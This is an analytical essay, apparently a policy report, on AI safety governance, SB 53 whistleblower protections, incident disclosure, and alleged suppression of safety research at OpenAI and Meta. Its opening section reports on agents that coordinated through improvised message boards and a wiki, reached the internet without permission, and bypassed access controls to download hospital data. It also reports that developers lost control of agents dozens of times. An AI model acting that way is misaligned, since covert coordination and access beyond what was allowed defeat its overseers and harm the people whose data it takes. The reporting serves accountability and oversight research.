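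The technical report revealed that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

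OpenAI therefore disclosed both a warning and a decision to continue. This is evidence of an override but not of decision capture, because nothing in Axios's account points to a commercial reason for the decision, and on-call staff may have misjudged the alert.

OpenAI had also not disclosed a related incident, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board while doing ordinary web searches. Outside researchers published the story in early September, and MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, credits Reuters with reporting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, infers that OpenAI knew about the incident before the Hugging Face breach, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses had viewed the wiki just before the activity stopped. He also says OpenAI excluded the incident from an outside review by METR and Redwood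 Research, an AI safety organization. He concludes that companies should no longer be able to choose whether to disclose such events. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident and called for more transparency, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'*.

In mid-September OpenAI released six more reports under a new disclosure framework, and by 16 October its public list had 19 incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most occurred in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data.

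The public list may be far from complete. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misbehaviour by its models. California's Attorney General later said that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These figures may count different things, since one incident can affect several organizations, but both are much larger than 19.

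### Investigations and lawsuits

Publicity about the incidents did have consequences for OpenAI. Axios reported in August that the company had paused some work on models and delayed its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others asked it to preserve documents. California served a subpoena in late September as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states have also sued the company.

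The California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that it could not contain them. It attributes this conduct to a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These allegations are unproven, but if the state proves them, the case will be much stronger evidence of decision capture than OpenAI's technical report.

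The suit does not seem to rely on SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the LessWrong forum, lists claims under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Penalties under the unfair competition law are $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI company and its Foundation, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted the people whom OpenAI misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

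The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company facing several lawsuits has legal reasons to limit what it hands over. But if the allegation is true, even a regulator with subpoena power did not get the full record in the first few months.

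These consequences also make voluntary disclosure less attractive. OpenAI's admissions now help the states that are suing it, while a competitor that stayed silent about similar incidents might avoid a lawsuit. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed such a failure within weeks. A legal duty to disclose such incidents would reduce the advantage of silence, although developers could still benefit from weak monitoring if the duty began only when they discovered an incident.

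### Disputed and rewritten frameworks

A possible breach of SB 53 had arisen much earlier, in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated a high cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required at that risk level.

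OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that, without a definitive test of such autonomy, it had relied on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous tasks.

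The published framework let outsiders raise a specific objection within days of the release. But OpenAI had interpreted its own rule in the safety report that accompanied the model, and the public could not see how it had reached that interpretation, so outsiders could not easily tell a badly drafted rule from a deliberate override. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December, California had not announced any penalty under SB 53 or any finding that a developer had broken its own framework.

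Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. Developers can have honest reasons for such changes, such as learning that a threshold measured the wrong thing. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes, but it does not let the state reject a poor one. A company that expects a model to exceed a threshold can therefore raise the threshold first and still comply with the law when it releases the model.

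## Protection for employees who report risks

A company can commission a second, more favourable risk assessment and publish only that one. An employee who has read both could alert a regulator, but might be fired for it. Whistleblower protection makes it illegal for a company to punish employees for making certain reports to certain people.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken the law and report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Since 2014 the law has explicitly covered internal reports and reports that employees make as part of their job, according to Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower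 Retaliation Law*.

General whistleblower law protects employees who report false accounts better than those who report dangerous AI models, because releasing a dangerous model may be lawful. For example, if an OpenAI employee had gone to a regulator in April 2025 with doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the general law would probably not have protected them, because no law clearly prohibited a sycophantic chatbot.

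The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's general whistleblower law leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models and look for weaknesses. New York's law covers contractors and also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

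In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from them and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

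On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. In the text, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reproduces, they asked AI companies for four commitments:

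- Companies would not prohibit or punish criticism about risks.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.
- Companies would support open criticism, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

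Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details of what OpenAI had done wrong. The confidentiality agreements they were protesting may explain the omission, but readers still could not judge how serious the dangers were. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

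### SB 53's protections

SB 53 extended protection to some employees who report a catastrophic danger when the company has broken no law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 also expanded what all employees can report with protection, because it created new duties on frameworks, reports and incidents, and the general law protects reports of any breach.

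| | Report of a catastrophic danger | Report of a breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Covered employees | All employees |
| What they must have reasonable cause to believe | The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | The company has broken the law |
| Recipients outside the company | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency |
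| Recipients inside the company | Someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | Someone with authority over the employee, or another employee who can investigate or correct the problem |

The employee can be mistaken and still have reasonable cause, as long as the information available would have led a sensible person to the same belief. But the danger must meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

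The two kinds of report also differ on trade secrets. The general law does not stop employers from acting against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The new section on catastrophic dangers, as FindLaw reproduces it, contains no such exception. It also forbids contracts and policies that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A company could still ask departing staff not to criticize it in public, because the section does not list the public as a recipient of protected reports.

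Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. This makes directors more likely to hear about an objection that managers have dismissed. But a danger reported just after a quarterly update might not reach the board for almost three months, and the company may have released the model by then.

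Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI warns that an employee could use the channel properly, have their identity exposed, and then have no claim under the new section. Companies can probably work out who wrote some reports, particularly if few employees can use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try.

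**Burden of proof.** Suppose a company dismisses a covered employee, citing poor performance, a month after she warns the Attorney General about a model. In court she must show that her warning was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not be the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard is much higher than "more likely than not", and the company has most of the relevant records.

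**Remedies.** A covered employee can ask a court for an order against retaliation before the case is decided. The court must consider whether the company's action will discourage other covered employees from using their rights. The company cannot suspend the order by appealing. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

Workers cannot be certain of recovering legal fees under SB 53. Greenberg Traurig's *Court of Appeals Decision May Offer Employers Relief for Attorneys Fees* (2025) describes *Lampkin*, a case under the general law. The employer proved it would have acted the same way anyway, so the worker obtained no relief and could not recover legal fees. SB 53 uses similar wording on fees, so courts may treat its cases the same way.

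The civil penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of the maximum for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. A lawsuit for damages or an order to reinstate the employee is a much stronger deterrent.

### The dispute over who is covered

The Institute for Law & AI considers SB 53 a substantial improvement with serious gaps. It expects the law to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and sees an advantage in focusing protection on them because they are best placed to assess the risks. The law may also cover staff who protect a model's weights, since the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of weights that damages property. However, a court could read the law to cover only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risks.

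This ambiguity matters even if courts eventually choose the broad reading, because an engineer who notices that a monitoring system has stopped recording a model's actions has to decide whether to report it before any court has ruled. An engineer who wrongly assumes that the law protects the report could lose their career.

The Institute also criticizes the threshold for catastrophic risk. A danger that could kill 49 people in one incident would not meet it, and neither would one that could kill hundreds in separate incidents. Few employees can estimate the toll of a new kind of accident with that precision. But employees of AI companies constantly disagree about risk, and a low threshold could turn many ordinary disputes over releases into lawsuits.

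Abra Ganz of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and Karl Koch, founder of the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative, object in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* to how much the law expects of individuals. They point out that a developer must publish an assessment of catastrophic risk but need not give the specifics of each danger or update the assessment when it discovers a new one. An employee who knows about the danger may be the only person able to report it.

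They also regret that legislators cut protection for outside evaluators from the bill at the last minute. If an evaluator finds a serious danger and cannot persuade the developer to act, a confidentiality agreement may forbid them from telling a regulator. The Institute lists the same gap. Legislators could close it with little loss of confidentiality, because the evaluator already has the information and the regulator can keep it secret.

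Employees also need someone competent to report to. Koch's organization surveyed frontier lab employees, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not give the number of respondents, and people who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried. Still, employees have reason to doubt that the government would act on a danger when the company has not broken the law, because the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases.

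### The federal bill and the EU directive

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI, or failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths to qualify. Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own managers. Courts could order a company to reinstate an employee and pay double the lost wages.

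The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Act extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former workers, job applicants and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. It also protects whistleblowers who go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or if the authorities have failed to act on a report. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency.

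The directive still requires a breach of EU law, but ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. Ganz and Koch suggest that American employees may take their concerns to the EU's AI Office, which has opened a channel for whistleblowers. However, someone dismissed in San Francisco would have difficulty enforcing European protections in a Californian court.

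### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best evidence on whistleblowing comes from other industries. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The sample includes only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

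Dyck and colleagues also found evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue over fraud against the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such lawsuits are common in health care because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

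SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. Even if California paid them 15 to 30 percent of the law's largest penalty, $1 million, they would get $150,000 to $300,000. That might not compensate a senior AI researcher who gives up valuable stock and may struggle to find another job in the industry.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied internal channels like the one SB 53 requires. They used more than a million reports from US public companies, supplied by a firm that runs reporting systems. A one-standard-deviation increase in employee reports was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

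The reports may have helped managers fix problems early, or well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. Either way, a large number of internal reports does not necessarily mean that a company is badly run, and a developer that receives none should not find that very reassuring.

Fraud is an imperfect comparison for AI risk. An employee who exposes fraud usually has documentary evidence that investigators can check, while one who thinks a model is too dangerous to release is making a prediction, and honest colleagues may disagree with it. If the company releases the model and nothing goes wrong, the warning may still have been reasonable. Rewards based on recovered money would also do little to encourage warnings about harm that has not occurred.

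The comparison with fraud is much closer when a company hides a test result or lies about following its safety framework. These are also the cases in which SB 53 protects all employees who report. The evidence from fraud therefore supports this part of the law more strongly than the part on lawful dangers.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

Before 2026, OpenAI had dismissed employees who raised concerns about safety or security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, wrote a memo about protecting the company's model weights and research secrets from espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* Aschenbrenner's claim that human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside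 researchers for comments, after removing sensitive details. The company said his concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, she had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would allow erotic conversations, because she worried about harm to users and doubted that the company could keep teenagers out. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

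SB 53, which took effect that month, would probably not have protected Beiermeister's objections, because chatbots that harm users one at a time do not meet its definition of catastrophic risk. In both cases OpenAI gave misconduct as the reason, and outsiders could not tell whether that was the real reason.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

The best-documented case began on 1 October 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's review of it.

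OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. The company told reporters that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the evidence or describe the violations.

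The day before, the three had published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied dealing with outsiders beyond their job mandates. Each gave a different account of what had happened.

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter's explanation is that the company was still developing its policies during an unprecedented investigation, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.
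- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- **Wang**, a programme manager, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

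The three also denied leaking information for an article in *The Information* on 1 September about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, which conflicts with Korbak's account of what he was told. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, adds that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. It also notes that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after its president signed the White House Accord, which includes a commitment to outside evaluation.

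The timing is awkward for OpenAI but does not prove why it dismissed the three. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Managers may instead have sincerely thought the three had shared too much. Some facts fit OpenAI's denial. For example, 394 of its employees had signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, and the company is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing.

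The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it named METR among its assessors. The three also said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, because staff who do not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure of following it. No survey has measured the effect.

### Would SB 53 have covered them?

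For each researcher, the answer depends on the reason for the dismissal. The table uses the reasons that the three say OpenAI gave them.

| Condition | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| Reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Told a protected recipient | No | Not when he spoke to outside groups, but probably when he spoke to executives | No relevant report |

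One kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring. Korbak and Balesni both researched how to monitor models' reasoning, so they fit the definition of a covered employee well. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It is less clear whether that made her responsible for the risk of such incidents.

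The Hugging Face breach fell far short of a catastrophe, but an employee could reasonably believe that the same failure would cause one next time. Balesni's concern that models were becoming harder to monitor is serious, but a court might find it too general to be a "specific and substantial danger". Neither man has said publicly that he reported a breach of SB 53, and opening an email by accident is not a report of danger.

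The recipient condition is the most damaging to their case. SB 53's new section protects only reports made to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee. METR is none of these, so the section would not have protected Korbak even if he had told METR about an imminent catastrophe. Other AI companies and safety groups are not protected recipients either. Balesni would have a better claim if he had warned executives about a qualifying danger and that warning had contributed to his dismissal, but he says he was given a different reason.

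**Burden of proof.** If one of the employees met the other conditions, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason for its action. Its public statements would not be enough, but in court it could produce messages, policies and witnesses. A breach of confidentiality would not count as an independent reason if it consisted only of making the protected report.

On the public facts, SB 53 probably would not have protected any of the three. Restoring the clause that legislators cut would not have helped, because it covered evaluators who raise concerns, not employees who talk to evaluators. The federal bill does not list evaluators as recipients of protected reports either. The signatories of the 2024 letter asked for a route to an independent organization with relevant expertise, and that route is still missing.

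### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to control what employees share. Some of that information could help attackers or competitors, like the material companies redact from evaluators' reports. An investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach may also involve another company's private data. Employees can misjudge what is safe to release, and some may have personal grievances.

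Confidentiality can help safety research. If managers expect leaks, they may restrict test results to a small group, leaving fewer people able to notice a mistake. Companies also let outside evaluators see private material only because they expect the evaluators to protect it.

These reasons weigh heavily against posting secrets online but much less against reporting them confidentially to the Attorney General, who has no commercial use for them. Sharing them with METR falls between the two. OpenAI had chosen METR to investigate and was already sharing private information with it, but that does not mean every employee could share everything.

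The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Written rules on who may share what with an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and help a court or the board tell whether a dismissed employee had broken those rules.

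## Whether each remedy repairs only one failure

If the matching argument is right, anyone who cannot adopt every remedy at once should first work out which failure is worse, as a simple model shows.

### The chance of stopping a dangerous release

Let d be the chance that someone finds a danger in a new AI model and reports it accurately to the people who decide on its release. Let h be the chance that those people heed the report. The chance that the company stops a dangerous release is then d × h. Findings capture lowers d, and decision capture lowers h. The numbers below are illustrative.

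| Situation | d | h | Chance of stopping the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Twice as much heed | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Perfect detection adds little because the decision-makers still ignore 70% of the reports. The result cannot exceed 0.30 until they ignore fewer reports.

A small increase of x in d adds x × h to the result, while the same increase in h adds x × d. At the starting point, d is three times h, so a point of h adds three times as much as a point of d. If both cost the same, the company should improve h first. If a point of h costs more than three times as much as a point of d, improving detection is the better investment.

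Using this rule requires knowing which factor is smaller, and outsiders seldom know. A danger that nobody finds leaves no record, and an override may become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. Several of the objections below are to the model's assumption that a remedy for one factor leaves the other unchanged.

### Executives who control both research and release

The same executives may control both the research budget and the release date, so the two failures may not be as separate as the matching argument assumes. Fortune (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the original GPT-4o before its launch. Such a deadline makes testers less likely to find a danger, and an executive committed to the launch date may also resist a late warning.

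If a shared cause holds both the chance of detecting a danger (d) and the chance that executives heed the finding (h) down to 0.3, the chance of stopping a dangerous release is 0.09. Perfect detection would raise it to 0.30. A single change in the executives' incentives, such as the board no longer tying their bonuses to launch dates, would raise it to 0.36 if it increased both d and h to 0.6.

The same motive does not always lead executives both to bias findings and to override them. Morton Thiokol's executives overrode their engineers' warning about the Challenger launch, but they had not altered it. A remedy for one failure can also work while the motive persists. For example, a re-test with new prompts will expose a misleading safety score no matter how much executives want to release the model. Changing what executives want may be the better remedy, but it is also the one they can most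 easily resist.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on child safety in virtual reality. *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* reports the allegation that Meta deleted or manipulated studies showing that children as young as 10 had encountered sexual harassment, grooming and violence.

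*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) describes lawyers reviewing plans, data and reports at every stage of sensitive research. Sattizahn says Meta softened or deleted findings and had recordings and notes destroyed. In his first studies of Meta's headsets, 44% of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, from rudeness to sexual advances. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know.

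TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* gives one example of the alleged destruction. A teenager told researchers that headset users had sexually harassed his younger brother, and a supervisor allegedly ordered the recordings deleted. Meta spokeswoman Dani Lever replied that privacy law required the company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. She said that Meta had no blanket ban on research about young children, and called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples. Meta also said that lawyers never edit results and that it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

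Sattizahn (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, answers each point. He says the researchers did not interview the younger child or collect identifying details, and that the boy's mother had consented. He also says that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies, and that lawyers had edited the results in nearly all of his reports since late 2021. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, also points out that nobody had alleged a blanket ban.

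Privacy law might explain the deleted recordings if Sattizahn is wrong about consent, but it does not explain why Meta would remove survey questions about users' emotional harm. The figure of 180 shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers changed it. Comparing drafts from before and after legal review could resolve that dispute, and the whistleblowers say they gave Congress thousands of pages of documents.

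If the allegations are true, most of them describe findings capture, but one is harder to classify. Sattizahn says that Meta opened Horizon Worlds, its main virtual reality app, to children and to people on phones and computers without researching how to make this safe. Leaders allegedly told him that they wanted to increase user engagement. Nobody altered or overrode a finding, because executives had made a commercial decision not to look for one.

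The researcher was already asking to do more research, which is the remedy a defender of the matching argument could propose if they saw this as a shortage of evidence. Only someone with power over the launch could have made Meta wait, and the matching argument reserves that kind of remedy for overridden findings.

### Weaker findings after a leak

A company that can no longer ignore its researchers may weaken their findings instead. Suppose a reform raises h from 0.3 to 0.9, and managers respond by restricting research so that d falls from 0.9 to 0.4. The chance of stopping a dangerous release then rises from 0.27 to 0.36, but it would have risen to 0.81 if d had stayed the same. If d fell below 0.3, the company would stop fewer dangerous releases than before the reform.

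Something like this may have happened at Meta. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a recent employee, leaked internal research on harm to teenagers. Sattizahn says the company responded by telling researchers how to write reports to limit its risk, and by restricting access to the internal groups where teams shared data. Anneke Buffone, whose work on addictive use was among the leaked documents, gives a similar account in Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026). She says that Meta increasingly restricted safety research after the leak, and that she could no longer ask certain questions and had to state safety findings in weaker terms.

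Both have come into conflict with Meta. The company dismissed Buffone in 2025, and she has testified against it in a trial in Tennessee. However, they worked on different products, so a single difficult manager is an unlikely explanation. A CNBC article that the blogger Currier quotes also reports that Meta began clamping down on its research teams after Haugen's leak.

Lawsuits may also discourage companies from studying harms, since a company that never measures a harm has no damaging study to hand over in court. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta after seeing its internal research. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that companies will do less sensitive research when it creates legal risk, and extends the concern to AI developers.

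The best reply is that this objection supports using both kinds of remedy together. If managers cancel a study or delete a question, an evaluator with access to the company's research plans can notice. The evidence from Meta also suggests that restricting research has a limited effect. Sattizahn produced the 44% figure after the alleged clampdown, and the efforts to suppress research gave several employees something new to report.

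### OpenAI's economic research

OpenAI's economic research team studies how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), drawing on a WIRED investigation, reports that his farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on economic harm, such as job losses, and preferred positive ones, such as an estimate that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

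OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, as the leading company in AI, also had to take responsibility for outcomes.

More specific allegations followed in 2026. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, discusses a *New York Times* report in which anonymous sources said that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had killed or sidelined five projects:

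- the environmental effects of AI
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between urban and rural use
- ChatGPT's influence on users' career decisions
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told the newspaper that he wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". That is a defensible reason to drop a long-run forecast about a very new technology, but a weaker one for dropping a study of who uses ChatGPT, which only requires counting. Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows what the projects would have found, and every company has to turn down some research.

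The reporting line gives critics another reason for suspicion. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reports to Lehane, whose job includes protecting the company's reputation. If so, one executive could influence both what economists study and how the company responds to their results.

This case is borderline because a decision not to publish can leave the company fully informed and everyone else with a biased record. Legislators deciding how to respond to job losses would then rely on a misleading selection of studies, which is findings capture. Independent replication could not help them without a published result to repeat. The public learned about the dispute from departing staff and anonymous sources, although under the matching argument, whistleblowing is a remedy for overridden findings.

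A defender could reply that such disclosures expose bias without correcting it. Readers know that some studies may be missing, but they don't have the results. Outsiders would need access to OpenAI's data to get them, as the matching argument recommends. OpenAI Foundation's *Head of Econ Lab*, a job advertisement, suggests another source of research. But the Foundation's board overlaps with the company's, so its economists might face some of the same pressure.

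### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes how a company could take a reckless risk even if nobody in it knowingly puts profit before safety.

In the essay's example, a company must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. Financially, the end of the world is no worse for the company than bankruptcy, so a company that cared only about money would take the 10% risk. The employees would rather lose the market share, but several mechanisms could prevent the company from doing what they prefer.

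People's estimates of the risk vary, so if the company hires people who think the risk is much lower than 10%, they will honestly support taking it.

An employee who objects expects the company to replace them with someone who will comply. Unless many employees object together, each may decide that objecting would achieve nothing.

When information is divided, recognizing the danger may require three facts, each known to a different team. If each fact independently has an 80% chance of reaching the decision-makers, they will receive all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

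None of these mechanisms needs a deliberate plan. Hiring is the most awkward for the matching argument because the findings can be accurate and the decision sincere, so neither "biased" nor "overridden" describes the failure. Whistleblower protection would do little in a company where nobody sees anything to report. People the company's recruiters did not select might help more, such as outside evaluators or directors elected by a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

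The essay states explicitly that it describes what could happen, not how AI companies actually work. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI agrees that selective hiring is very real, because many people worried about human extinction refuse to join the company or leave under stress. But the commenter doubts that compartmentalization matters much and says the company rarely dismisses people for caring about extinction. The comment seems to predate OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026.

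Another commenter suggests that employees may support a risky release because they think a more reckless competitor would replace their company if it failed. If that judgement is sound, no capture has occurred. But people at so many rival companies each believe theirs is the one that would use power well, which is suspicious.

### Remedies with more than one use

The claim that a remedy for one failure does little for the other is the most vulnerable to counterexamples, because every remedy in the matching argument has at least some use against both biased and overridden findings.

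| Remedy | Against biased findings | Against overridden findings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent replication | Corrects a misleading test result | Makes a published warning harder to ignore |
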